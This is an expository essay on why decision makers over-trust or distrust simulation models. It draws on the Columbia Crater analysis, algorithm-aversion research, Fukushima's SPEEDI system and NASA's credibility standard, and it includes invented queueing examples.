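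Someone who checked the inputs one at a time might not have been alarmed. Four of the debris inputs had stated limits, and three (the ratio of length to diameter, the density and the speed) were within them. The fourth, the diameter, was 6 inches, against a maximum of 2. If the other inputs stay the same, the predicted depth of damage increases in proportion to the size of the debris, but no test had shown whether this holds for debris three times the maximum diameter.

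The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this foam. The engineer did not consult the more experienced group in California that had done or overseen all such analyses until then.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this prediction. Crater had predicted deeper damage in the tests than actually occurred, so engineers considered it conservative. The equation also left out a dense lower layer in each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile material above it. The team concluded that the foam would have stopped at the dense layer.

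Both reasons were plausible, but neither had been shown to hold for a block this large. Crater had proved conservative with small projectiles, but the board found that its precision was unknown outside the validated limits, so it could have overestimated or underestimated the damage from a large block. The dense layer did exist, but nobody had tested whether it would stop a block of this size.

The team treated the wing's leading edge in the same way. It is made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. Engineers had a similar equation for this material, which they had tested with ice less than four inches long. According to the equation, debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some engineers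 were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge, where the foam had made the fatal hole.

The case therefore shows both over-trust and distrust. The engineers over-trusted Crater when they applied it far outside its range and assumed it would still overestimate damage there. They also gave its output too little weight, dismissing a prediction of serious damage on grounds they had not tested. If Crater was reliable for a block this large, its answer was alarming, and if it was not, they had no calculation to show that the shuttle was safe.

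The second failure was to treat doubt about an alarming result as evidence of safety. This was not simple distrust, because doubt was warranted for a tool used so far outside its range. Nor did the accident prove Crater right, since its prediction was about the tiles and the fatal damage was to the leading edge. But warranted doubt would have left the question open. The engineers wanted photographs of the wing to settle it, but managers did not obtain any.

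### How the caveats disappeared

On the morning of 24 January, the team's findings went through several people within two hours. The table shows what people at each stage said or wrote about the foam strike.

| Stage | Conclusion | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7 a.m. | The analysis did not show a threat to safe flight | Point of impact unknown; debris hundreds of times larger than Crater's test pieces |
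| Oral summary to senior managers, from 8 a.m. | Possibly significant tile damage, but no burn-through | "A lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size, point of impact and angle; nothing about Crater's limits |
| The chair's restatement at that meeting | No burn-through, so only repairs after landing | None |
| Engineering support log, 8:59 a.m. | No threat to safe flight, but repairs likely | None |
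| Official minutes of the managers' meeting | No mention of the strike | None |

The engineers stated the most important caveat, the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3, but put it on the last line of their slide on the tile tests, under a title that referred to "conservatism". The managers spent about three minutes discussing the engineers' 40-minute briefing. The manager who summarised it had no charts with him. He introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool", which was true but made it sound more reliable than it was for this purpose.

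This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because each person shortens what they have heard and keeps what seems to matter to the next listener. The chair of the meeting, Linda Ham, wanted to know whether the strike threatened the flight. A yes-or-no question leaves little room for the answer that the engineers could not tell from the tool. No manager asked a technical question, and the board found that the engineers should have given managers a range of uncertainty and that managers should have demanded one.

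An observer can easily check for this sign of over-trust in any organisation that keeps records by comparing the modeller's note with the final minutes to see which qualifications are missing. The most important qualification to look for is any statement of where the model has not been checked, because a reader of the minutes cannot work that out from the result.

Misunderstanding Crater was only one reason managers misjudged the danger. On 17 January, before any analysis had started, they had already said that the strike posed no safety problem. Foam had hit earlier shuttles, which had all landed safely, and a trusted tile specialist told managers that this strike was a maintenance matter too. Ham also said on 21 January that nobody could do much about damage during the flight. The summary of 24 January matched what managers already believed, which may be why nobody questioned it.

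The engineers' agreement is also hard to interpret. On 27 January, a manager asked several of them whether they accepted that there was no threat to safe flight, and all did. Most of the structural engineers at the space centre still wanted photographs. They relied on the analysis by endorsing its conclusion, but their wish for photographs suggests that they did not fully trust it. NASA's later standard for models and simulations is partly a response to failures like these.

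### The certainty trough

The engineer who ran Crater had reservations about it, but the managers who heard about it second-hand did not mention any. This fits what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that people do not simply become more confident in a technology as they get closer to it.

The pattern can be pictured as a graph, with distance from the making of a technology along the bottom and uncertainty about it up the side. The people who build the technology are fairly uncertain, because they know its flaws. Uncertainty drops to a trough among those who use or support the technology without having built it, then rises again among outsiders who are hostile to it or prefer a different one.

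Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist who works with models, described well how people close to the models see them in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them." She and other scientists still rely on climate models, but they constantly check them against observations. Working closely with the models seems to have made her more willing to test them.

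Many decision makers belong in the trough. A planning director who commissioned a demand model and presents its charts but has never seen its code is close enough to the model to feel committed to it, but too far from it to know its flaws. One way to check for this is to ask the director and the modeller separately for the model's three worst weaknesses. If the modeller answers at once and the director cannot name any, the director's confidence does not come from knowing the model well.

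The trough is a rough guide, however, because MacKenzie offered it as a schematic pattern suggested by several pieces of research, not as a measured curve. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the idea by interviewing and observing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with. She found it hard to separate producers from users, since many groups contribute to one climate model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' shortcomings.

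This second finding matters more in practice. If builders can miss faults that some users notice, decision makers have reason to ask not only the builders but also people who know the real system well and have no stake in the model.

The *Columbia* case partly supports both MacKenzie and Lahsen. Managers were more confident than the engineer who ran the analysis, as MacKenzie's trough would suggest. But the team closest to the analysis also explained away an alarming result, and some of the most worried people were landing specialists elsewhere in NASA who had taken no part in it. The tile specialist who reassured managers was an expert on tiles but not on the leading edge. "Distance" should therefore be measured from the particular question, since someone can be close to one part of a system and far from the part that fails.

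### Cisco and Nike

People often cite two business losses from 2001 as warnings against trusting forecasting software. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of excess stock. Nike blamed new demand-planning software for a shortfall of about $100 million in sales.

The losses are well established, but it is much less clear that over-reliance caused them. Cisco's customers had placed duplicate orders during a period of shortages before demand collapsed, so its planners may have had misleading data rather than too much faith in a forecast. Nike's trouble came while it was introducing the software, so the software or its installation may have been faulty. A company can lose money on a bad forecast that it had good reason to believe. To call either case over-trust, one would have to show that the planners ignored reasons they had at the time to doubt the figures.

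### When the choice came first

These signs point to over-trust only if the decision maker believes the model, and some may not. Suppose a hospital board has already decided to build 600 beds when it commissions a simulation, which gives 540. The chair asks for another run with higher population growth, then for one with longer stays, and publishes the run that gives 605. The chair may know the model's weaknesses well and have used them to get that figure, but to an outsider the board would seem to have put too much faith in one scenario.

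*Climate Models as Economic Guides* describes models of the impact of climate policy as "theorists' tools, not policy justification tools". A theorist can learn from a model that turns out to be wrong, while someone justifying a policy only needs the model to give the right answer.

Over-trust is hard to diagnose from behaviour because strategic use of a model can look identical. People who examine unwelcome results far more closely than welcome ones may be using the model strategically. But people who sincerely believe that there is no danger will do the same, so uneven scrutiny shows that someone favours a conclusion, not whether they believe the model. The *Columbia* engineers found two arguments against Crater's alarming prediction, and managers asked no technical questions about the reassuring conclusion, but nothing in the board's account suggests that the engineers were trying to deceive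 anyone.

The order of events is more informative. An observer can check whether the choice came before the first run, how many runs the decision maker requested and what happened to the unpublished ones. Asking in advance which result would change the decision is better still. A board that would build fewer beds if the simulation gave less than 550 is using it to decide. If no result would change the decision, the simulation serves another purpose, which may be legitimate. A funding body may require a simulation, or the board may want to check a choice it made on other good grounds and be willing to publish the result either way.

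The distinction affects how to respond. A director who over-trusts a model may benefit from learning about its limits, but someone who is using it strategically could use the same lesson to get better at choosing assumptions. In that case, it would help more to have someone else choose the assumptions before the first run, and to publish every run.

Strategic use also depends on other people's over-trust. The chair's figure of 605 beds will persuade the funding body only if its members accept it without question. They can protect themselves by asking to see the other runs, even if they never learn what the chair believed.

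## How to recognise distrust and where it comes from

Distrust is often easier to notice than over-trust, because a manager who ignores a simulation has to get a figure from somewhere else. It is harder to find out why the manager ignored it. People who do not understand a model may reject it because its answer seems absurd, because they once saw it make a mistake, or because they suspect the data or the modeller. Others believe the result but reject it because they do not want to be held responsible for it.

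### A correct result that looks like a bug

Suppose a walk-in clinic has one nurse, who can see 10 patients an hour on average. Patients arrive at random, and some take longer than others. For the standard random pattern of arrivals and service times, queueing theory gives the average wait to see the nurse:

mean wait = utilisation / (service rate − arrival rate)

Utilisation is the fraction of time the nurse is busy. At 8 arrivals an hour, the mean wait is 0.8 / (10 − 8) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it is 0.95 / (10 − 9.5) = 1.9 hours, or 114 minutes.

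Arrivals have risen by 19%. A manager who assumes that waiting rises by about the same percentage will expect a wait of 29 minutes and mistake the correct answer for a bug. Experience of quieter clinics would not have corrected this assumption, because a 19% rise from 4 arrivals an hour to 4.75 would add less than a minute and a half to the average wait.

Waits grow so much at the busy clinic because the nurse can clear a backlog only when she has spare capacity. At 8 arrivals an hour, she can see two more patients an hour than arrive, so a queue of ten takes five hours to clear on average. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the queue shrinks by only one patient every two hours on average, so clearing it takes 20 hours, and more bad luck will probably lengthen it in the meantime.

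The manager might still be right to doubt the figure. The formula gives a long-run average, and at 9.5 arrivals an hour the queue would need days of continuous operation to settle to that average. If the clinic opens with an empty waiting room each morning and closes after eight hours, the average wait will be well below 114 minutes. Some patients will also give up and leave. A manager who raised either point would have found a fault in how the modeller applied the formula.

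People show distrust of this kind when they call a result wrong because of its size but cannot say what in the model might have caused the error. They may also stop asking questions as soon as the modeller changes something and the number falls. The *Columbia* engineers at least gave technical reasons for discounting Crater's prediction.

### One visible mistake

People can also lose trust in a model because they have seen it fail. To test this, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as university admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. The researchers told participants that thoughtful analysts had built the model, but did not teach them its formula.

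Participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, of their own forecasts, of both or of neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen the model's forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion.

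Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. This pattern held across five studies with about 2,400 participants. The model outperformed the humans in all five, so participants who avoided it chose the worse forecaster. Pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation, because in one study participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts.

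Newer experiments suggest that distrust depends on the kind of mistake, and that people may not be much more forgiving of each other than of algorithms. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman presented four experiments in 2026 in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. They define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Participants were more put off an algorithm by blatant mistakes than by equally wrong ones that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. In another, giving participants more expertise weakened the effect.

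This may explain why decision makers who do not know a model react strongly to small faults. A hospital director is unlikely to notice that a simulation uses the wrong distribution for lengths of stay, which could change the estimate of beds needed by dozens. The director will notice at once if a chart shows patients in a maternity unit that closed last year, even if this adds only two beds to the total. That error is a good reason to ask for more checks, since someone who missed it may have missed others, but not a reason to abandon the model.

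Distrust is the more likely explanation if the director still tells the story a year after the modeller corrected the chart, and has never asked how much the error changed the result. If nobody has tracked how often the staff's own estimates have been wrong, the director is also holding the model to a standard that has not been applied to the estimates that replaced it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

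Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm aversion, known as algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes a 2019 finding by Logg and colleagues that people were more likely to follow the same advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. They were often more confident in the algorithm's advice too, even though they knew little or nothing about how the algorithm worked.

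The two findings are compatible if people trust an algorithm until they see it err, as Dietvorst and colleagues suggested they may. How people see the task also matters. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports a 2025 meta-analysis in which Lu and seven co-authors statistically combined 163 studies of people's preferences between AI and humans. They found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise, people preferred humans.

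In those cases, people judging AI were on average half a standard deviation less favourable than people judging a human (*d* = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people judging a human would be more favourable than the average person judging AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found a smaller average aversion among consumers, *d* = −0.21, from 440 results and 76,142 participants. The equivalent share is about 58%, where 50% would mean no difference.

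On average, people therefore seem averse to AI, but so weakly that the task can reverse it. *Not all AI is created equal* also describes consumers' resistance as rapidly changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it. Lu and co-authors likewise found more appreciation in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, so people who think well of a tool may still not use it. Appreciation was also stronger when each participant judged only the AI or only the human. A board might therefore react better to a simulation presented alone than alongside a consultant's estimate, although nobody has shown this for simulations.

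Most of this research concerns recommendations, medical advice and similar services, not planning models. If its findings carry over, a hospital manager will readily accept that a computer is better at adding up thousands of patient records, but will resist the model when the local hospital seems to be a special case. "Our patients are different" is a common objection, and sometimes true. If the manager can say how they differ and the hospital's records show it, the modeller can correct the model.

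### Doubts about the data and the modeller

Interviews with people who use models in environmental management show what decision makers worry about when they have not been shown a particular mistake. *On Decision Makers’ Perceptions of What an Ecological Computer Model is* (2018) reports 17 interviews in Western Australia. The first eight were with senior decision makers in state agencies, and the other nine were with managers and researchers who had worked on projects using large marine models. These models simulate which species eat which, and how fishing, tourism and climate affect those species.

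Most interviewees found it hard to describe what an ecological model is or how it works, and saw it as a "black box". Many also worried that the data were sparse, out of date or from the wrong place. A third concern was that, even with good data, a skilled modeller could manipulate the parameters to produce whatever answer a decision maker wanted.

The researchers argue that modellers and decision makers disagree about where the main uncertainty lies. Modellers know that their data are poor, but expect the model to limit the resulting errors by ruling out results that break ecological or physical laws, such as a shark population that keeps growing after it has eaten all its prey. Decision makers are more doubtful about the model, and expect good local data to keep it realistic. A modeller who explains the food web at length may therefore not be answering the questions that decision makers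 have.

People who doubt the data will typically ask where and when the measurements were taken, and explaining the equations will not satisfy them. Their doubts are often sound, since the researchers accept that poor data are unavoidable in most ecological studies. But poor data do not always matter. If the shark count could be wrong by half without changing which fishing limit works best, an error of that size is no reason to reject the model as a guide to setting the limit.

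Decision makers can also suspect tuning when they see modellers change parameters and get different results. Modellers do this to explore what might happen under different conditions, and regard the spread of results as a property of the real system. A suspicious decision maker takes the same spread as evidence that the model can be made to support anything. Some people do misuse models in this way, like the imaginary hospital chair who kept asking for new runs until one gave 605 beds. The suspicion becomes distrust when no result could remove it, for example when a person treats unwelcome results as a sign of error and convenient ones as a sign of tuning.

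The interviews also showed distrust of people, including scientists and decision makers who use models to justify their choices. More documentation might not help much with this, and the researchers doubt it would have much effect on an existing project.

With only 17 participants from one state, the study cannot show how common these views are. All the participants in the first phase were scientists, so a board of accountants and councillors might have other worries. The researchers recorded people's opinions of models without recording how good the models were, so some of the suspicion may have been warranted.

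### Answering for a result one cannot explain

A hospital director may believe a simulation and still refuse to act on it, because the director will have to defend the decision. Suppose the hospital closes a ward on a consultant's advice and patients suffer. The director can repeat the consultant's reasons to an inquiry. If the advice came from a simulation the director does not understand, the director may only be able to say that the computer recommended it.

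The fear of blame may be reasonable. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. The Australian researchers concluded that decision makers may see relying on a model as risky because others cannot scrutinise the reasons for the decision. *Facets of Trust in Simulation Studies* (Harper, Mustafee and Yearworth, 2020) also cites a study of models used in policymaking, in which responsibility for acting on the results affected whether people accepted them.

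Decision makers sometimes leave a simulation unused for reasons other than distrust. One clue is that a director accepts a figure they had previously rejected once a respected person endorses it. This could be reasonable if that person checked the model, but if they only put their name to it, the director wanted protection from blame rather than evidence. Another clue is that a manager uses a simulation in private but leaves it out of the board paper. Proof that the model is accurate would do little for these decision makers, but a modeller willing to explain the result at a public meeting might help them a lot.

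### Why unused results do not prove distrust

Few published simulation studies report that anyone acted on their results. Harper and colleagues, who treat trust as a relationship among the modeller, the model and the people it serves, collected figures from earlier reviews. The share of studies reporting such action was 28% for supply chains, 14% for healthcare and 2% for hybrid models, which combine several simulation methods. Manufacturers, by contrast, routinely use simulations of assembly lines to make operational decisions.

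The low rates are based on what authors reported, so they do not measure decision makers' distrust. A hospital may act on a study after the paper is published, or the authors may not mention what the hospital did. A simulation can also succeed without changing anything, for example by showing that a proposed ward would not shorten waits.

Some studies never had a decision maker who could distrust them. A later paper by the same researchers, *The Issue of Trust and Implementation of Results in Healthcare Modeling* (2022), cites an older review in which only 7% of healthcare studies dealt with real-world applications. But this cannot fully explain the low rate of implementation. In a more recent review of hospital logistics simulations, nearly 80% of studies tackled an applied problem with real data and considerable user involvement, yet implementation was no more common than a decade or more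 earlier.

Other obstacles have little to do with whether people believe the results. Harper and colleagues list a lack of support from senior managers, results that arrive too late and costs that seem to outweigh the benefits.

Implementing a model's recommendations doesn't prove that decision makers trust the model, either. Harper and colleagues found few successful healthcare studies, one of which used a simple model to shorten waits for speech therapy. The study recommended cheap, low-risk changes, and Harper and colleagues point out that staff may already have known what the simulation showed.

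A count of published papers cannot show whether distrust explains an unused result, because it does not include whether the decision maker received the result in time, had the money and authority to act on it, or gave a reason for not doing so.

### SPEEDI at Fukushima

Japan's System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, or SPEEDI, simulates how the wind spreads radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant. It was running within hours of the earthquake and tsunami that disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, but officials did not use its results to plan the evacuation.

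SPEEDI was supposed to receive data on the release from another system connected to the plant. That connection failed when the plant lost power, because a piece of relay equipment had no backup battery. Installers had brought a cable that was too short in November 2010, and nobody had finished the job. The battery would have lasted only about two hours anyway, and the government's dedicated data line also failed that afternoon.

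Without data on the real release, the operators assumed that the plant was emitting one becquerel an hour, a tiny unit of radioactivity that served as a placeholder. For a steady release, the calculation has the form

dose rate at a place = release rate × dilution factor for that place

The simulation could estimate the dilution factor from the weather. This was enough to show that one village would receive ten times as much as another, because the release rate cancels out of the comparison. Predicting whether a village would receive a dangerous dose also required the true release rate, which was unknown.

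Officials thought that results from an assumed release did not show actual radiation levels, and they set evacuation zones by distance from the plant instead. On the evening of 11 March they ordered everyone within 3 km to leave, then extended the order to 10 km the next morning and 20 km that evening.

The official inquiries disagreed about whether SPEEDI should have guided the Fukushima evacuation. According to Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the government's investigation committee concluded that officials should have used it. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which reported to Japan's parliament, found that without emission data the results were not accurate or reliable enough to set evacuation zones. It added that some of those involved had known of this weakness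 before the accident, but nobody had corrected it.

Chino compared the predictions with readings from radiation monitors around the plant. SPEEDI had predicted the radioactive plumes' movement on 12, 15 and 16 March to within a few hours, but it did badly on two nearly calm mornings. Chino worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, so he had a stake in the result. He also could not check predictions for periods when the wind blew the plumes out to sea. But he used publicly available measurements and conceded that the absolute doses meant little.

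The inquiries' conclusions are easier to reconcile if we separate the decisions that SPEEDI might have informed. Officials needed to know doses to decide how far from the plant people had to move, so the missing data made it reasonable not to use SPEEDI for that decision. The missing data were a much weaker excuse for not using it to warn people against travelling in the same direction as the plume, because that warning did not depend on doses.

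At 2:32 on the morning of 15 March, officials at the emergency centre near the plant received a map that predicted rising radiation to the south from dawn and to the northwest in the evening, which almost matched the later measurements. According to the education ministry's own investigation, which Chino cites, the prediction allowed the ministry to send a monitoring team to the northwest immediately. But nobody turned it into advice for evacuees, and some residents of Minamisoma and Namie who left their towns that day probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

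Using the maps for evacuation would still have been risky. On the morning of 12 March, SPEEDI predicted that a release would blow out to sea until noon, but by late afternoon the predicted direction had shifted to the northwest and north. Anyone who planned a route from the morning's maps and did not check again could have sent people into danger. A circular evacuation zone is crude, but it does not depend on the wind. Communications were also damaged, so officials might not have been able to tell residents about a change of route.

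Distrust was only part of why SPEEDI went unused. The prime minister's office had taken over evacuation decisions from the bodies that were supposed to propose them. On 16 March, the education ministry decided that the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, should run SPEEDI, but the commission did not think it had taken over the system. Annual drills had included SPEEDI, but the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission found that the drills had become cosmetic and were of no use to participants in the accident.

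Officials then made the public more suspicious by publishing the results slowly. By mid-April, the agencies had almost agreed to withhold runs based on various assumed inputs because the results might confuse people, and they published the full set only after the chief cabinet secretary told them to. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Safety Commission had worked backwards from radiation measurements to estimate the release of radioactive material. Many people wrongly thought this estimate used data from the time of the accident that the government had ignored or hidden.

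Juraku, in *Critical Analysis of Dysfunction of Real-time Disaster Damage Simulation System*, found that systems like SPEEDI often lead some people to expect too much while others reject them completely. Japan's nuclear regulator has since decided not to use SPEEDI in future emergencies, although local residents have called for it to be kept or used more widely. Missing emission data would not justify ruling out every use, but the regulator could reasonably worry that an emergency is a bad time to explain that a map shows the direction of a plume and not the doses people would receive.

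### Telling distrust from warranted doubt

It is better to judge whether a person's doubt is warranted by checking the objection itself than by their tone, because an objection can be correct or just an excuse whether it is put rudely or politely. The table lists suggestions for what to look for in each case.

| Objection | Doubt is probably warranted if | Distrust is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
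| "That number can't be right" | The model omits something that would change the result, such as patients who leave the queue | The model matches records from similarly busy weeks, but the person still rejects it |
| "It got this wrong before" | The same fault could affect the present result | The modeller has fixed the fault, or it never affected this result |
| "The data are poor" | Plausible corrections to the data would change the decision | The decision would be the same with any plausible data |
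| "Somebody tuned it" | The modeller chose the assumptions after seeing the results, or will not release the other runs | Someone independent fixed the assumptions before the first run, and every run is public |
| "I can't defend this" | Nobody can explain the result | The modeller can explain it, but the person will not listen |

Warranted doubt is usually limited to particular uses of a tool. For example, an official might refuse to use SPEEDI to set the edge of an evacuation zone but still use it to decide where to send a monitoring team. An official who refuses to look at the map for any purpose is probably not distinguishing between uses. People with warranted doubts can also usually say what evidence would change their minds, and they change them when they get it.

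The alternative to a model needs the same scrutiny as the model. Suppose a bed forecast is typically wrong by 15% and last year's figure by 25%. A manager who rejects the forecast as inaccurate and reuses last year's figure has chosen the less accurate option. If the typical errors were reversed, the same choice would be sensible.

Someone can also reject a wrong result for a bad reason. If the walk-in clinic closes every evening, the manager who dismisses 114 minutes as absurd is correct that patients will not wait that long on average. But the manager would also have dismissed that figure for a clinic that never closes, where it would be right.

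## How to establish what a simulation can be trusted for

To judge whether someone trusts a simulation too much or too little, we first need to know how far it can be trusted. It makes sense to start from the decision the simulation will inform rather than from the model, because the decision determines which errors matter.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is one of the most detailed guides to this work. NASA wrote it in response to a 2004 report on what the whole agency should learn from the investigation into the loss of *Columbia*. The first full version came out in 2008, and the current version, the third, came out in March 2024. Its 43 requirements bind a project only if the people in charge adopt them, though NASA highly recommends them for critical decisions. A NASA handbook (2026) explains how to apply them.

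An imaginary telephone advice line can illustrate the steps. Four nurses answer calls day and night. Calls last six minutes on average, and between 20 and 28 arrive each hour. A modeller has built a simulation of the line, and its average waits match the real ones to within a minute. A neighbouring line is closing, and the manager must decide whether the same four nurses can take its calls too, for a total of 36 an hour. The manager will agree if the average wait stays under 15 minutes, and the simulation gives an average of 12.

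### The decision and the cost of being wrong

The manager should begin by writing down the decision, the result that would change it, and the harm a wrong result could do. Here, the model has to be accurate enough to distinguish a 12-minute wait from one longer than 15 minutes. If it is not, callers with chest pain may wait too long or hang up.

NASA rates how critical a simulation is by combining two five-level ratings, one for the seriousness of the consequences and one for the simulation's influence on the decision. Influence is highest when the simulation is the only evidence and lowest when the decision rests mainly on observations of the real system. A simulation that is the only evidence for a decision with moderate consequences is rated red, which means NASA considers it a clear candidate for the whole standard. If another credible model is available to support the decision, the rating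 drops to yellow, and managers can choose how much of the standard to apply. When a mistake could kill someone, the rating stays red unless observations of the real system provide most of the evidence.

The influence scale points to the easily overlooked option of depending less on the simulation. The manager could take the neighbouring line's calls for a trial week, with an arrangement to hand them back if waits grew too long. That would probably reveal more about waits at 36 calls an hour than another month's work on the model.

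### The planned use and the validated range

The modeller has compared the simulation with reality at 20 to 28 calls an hour, so the plan, at 36, lies outside the validated range even though the program still runs. NASA distinguishes a model's validated range from its limits, beyond which the model stops working properly. The validated range is usually smaller than the range within those limits.

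How much this matters depends on how the system behaves outside the range. For random calls, the standard queueing formula gives

average wait = chance that all four nurses are busy / (calls they can handle per hour − calls that arrive per hour)

At 36 calls an hour, the average wait is 0.79 / (40 − 36) hours, or 12 minutes. Suppose the nurses also spend 18 seconds writing notes after each call, and the modeller left this out. Each call then occupies a nurse for 6.3 minutes, so the four nurses can handle only 38.1 calls an hour. The average wait becomes 0.88 / (38.1 − 36) hours, or 25 minutes.

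At 28 calls an hour, the same omission changes the average wait only from 2.1 to 2.9 minutes, which the modeller would have counted as a match. The simulation could therefore have passed the comparison at every call volume the line had ever handled, despite an error that more than doubles the wait under the plan.

Assumptions can also fail outside the conditions they were meant for. In an example from NASA's handbook, engineers simulate airflow by treating air as a "perfect" gas. This simplification works below the speed of sound and slightly above it, but may fail at the high temperatures produced when a spacecraft enters a planet's atmosphere.

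NASA allows people to use a model outside its validated range only if the modellers attach a warning to the results stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results.

### The model, its inputs and its assumptions

NASA's handbook advises modellers to finish verification before they compare results with reality. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from a coding mistake or a faulty model. For the advice line, the modeller could verify the program by checking its average waits against the queueing formula.

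For validation, the handbook advises teams to decide what counts as a good match before they see the results, because people who are short of time or money may otherwise accept whatever match they get. At a minimum, NASA expects the uncertainty ranges of the model's result and the measurement to overlap. This is a weak test on its own, because wide ranges overlap more easily. A model that predicted a wait of 1 to 60 minutes would nearly always pass, so a useful criterion also limits how wide the ranges can be.

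Modellers often adjust a model's parameters until it fits the data. A good fit to those data then proves little, so the handbook suggests holding some data back to test the adjusted model.

Input data need separate checks. The handbook lists questions to ask, including who produced the data, whether they were measured or only estimated, and how many cases they cover. Someone who times a few drives on sunny days, for instance, will learn nothing about the effect of rain. Accurate data can also measure the wrong thing. The advice line's phone system records the length of every call to the second, but not the time nurses spend on notes.

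Uncertainty may come from chance or from ignorance. The manager cannot predict exactly when the next call will arrive, however much they study the calls, but the modeller could find out about the notes by sitting with a nurse for an hour. The handbook warns modellers against attributing uncertainty to chance too quickly, which is often easier but can produce very misleading results.

In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller changes each input a little to see which errors would change the decision. If the modeller had made calls 5% longer, the average wait would have risen to 25 minutes. The modeller could have discovered this without knowing about the notes. From this result, the manager would have learned that the plan depended on knowing, to within a few seconds, how long each call occupies a nurse, and someone might then have gone to check.

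### Who ran the model, and what they may use it for

A sound model can give a bad answer if someone runs it badly. NASA therefore requires that reports to decision makers state the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model. The handbook also recommends recording how they ran it and explaining every departure from the planned procedure. A simple precaution is to have the program copy all its inputs to a file, so that someone can compare them with what the team meant to enter.

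The last step is to write down what people may use the simulation for. For the advice line, the record might read:

- Permitted: choosing how many nurses to put on duty when 20 to 28 calls arrive an hour.
- Only with a warning: estimating waits at more than 28 calls an hour.
- Excluded: estimating how many callers will hang up, which the model leaves out.
- Review if: the nurses get new software or a new script that could change how long calls take.

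### Eleven factors and five levels

In its standard for models and simulations, NASA turns these checks into eleven factors and rates each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4 (the best evidence). Assessors rate five of them when the developers release a model and the other six whenever someone uses it. Earlier versions combined both groups in a single assessment of the results. The 2024 version separates them partly because the people who use a model often did not build it.

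The table applies the factors to the advice line. The ratings are invented for illustration, and the factor names are simplified.

| Factor | Evidence for the advice line | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **When the developers release the model** | | |
| Development data | Two years of phone records of known accuracy | 4 |
| Verification | Rigorous tests of the whole program; all important errors small enough | 3 |
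| Validation | Waits matched at 20 to 28 calls an hour, the line's full range at the time | 4 |
| Review of development | Favourable review by outside experts, covering the other four factors | 3 |
| Management of development | The team followed a formal process and documented that it had done so | 3 |
| **When someone uses the model** | | |
| Suitability for this use | No evidence that the model's omissions are acceptable at 36 calls an hour | 0 |
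| Input data | Phone records of known accuracy from both lines | 4 |
| Uncertainty | A numerical range that covers every source the team knew about | 3 |
| Robustness | The team varied only one of six inputs, the number of nurses | 2 |
| Review of this use | Colleagues formally reviewed the inputs, uncertainty and robustness, but not suitability | 2 |
| Management of this use | The team followed a formal process and documented that it had done so | 3 |

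The average is 31/11, or 2.8 out of 4, which seems respectable even though the simulation is wrong by 13 minutes. Averaging lets a strong factor offset a weak one, but excellent phone records cannot compensate for a model that leaves out part of the nurses' work. The top rating for validation is particularly misleading. It was correct when the developers released the model, and the new plan does not change it.

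NASA tells assessors not to combine the ratings. Project managers should instead set a minimum for each factor, and assessors should report any shortfall. If the manager had set a minimum of 3 for suitability, the report would show a gap of three levels on that factor, whatever the other ten ratings were. Reporting only the lowest rating would be safer than reporting the average, but decision makers also need to see which factor fell short and why, because a zero for paperwork is less serious than a zero for suitability.

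The ratings also depend on the assessor's judgement. A lenient assessor could give the advice line a 2 for suitability, because the program runs at 36 calls an hour and the plan differs only moderately from earlier uses. Level 1 requires the model's omissions to be acceptable for the new use, but NASA does not explicitly state that level 2 requires this too. A rating of 2 would bring the average to 3.0 and make the fatal weakness even harder to see.

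Even a correct rating measures only how rigorously people built and used a model, so it does not give the probability that the result is right. The scale grew out of work at NASA's Langley Research Center by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, whose paper *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations* proposed rating this rigour. Rigour makes errors less likely, but a careful team can still miss them.

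A simplified model can still earn a 4 for validation. Engineers use a model to predict how much power the International Space Station's solar panels will supply. It simplifies the station's shape and mostly ignores light reflected from nearby equipment, but its results agreed with video and electrical readings from orbit, so the handbook gives it as an example of level 4 for validation. Before a spacecraft's first mission, no such readings exist, so a model of it can reach level 3 at most. By the same reasoning, a model of an unbuilt hospital could not earn a 4.

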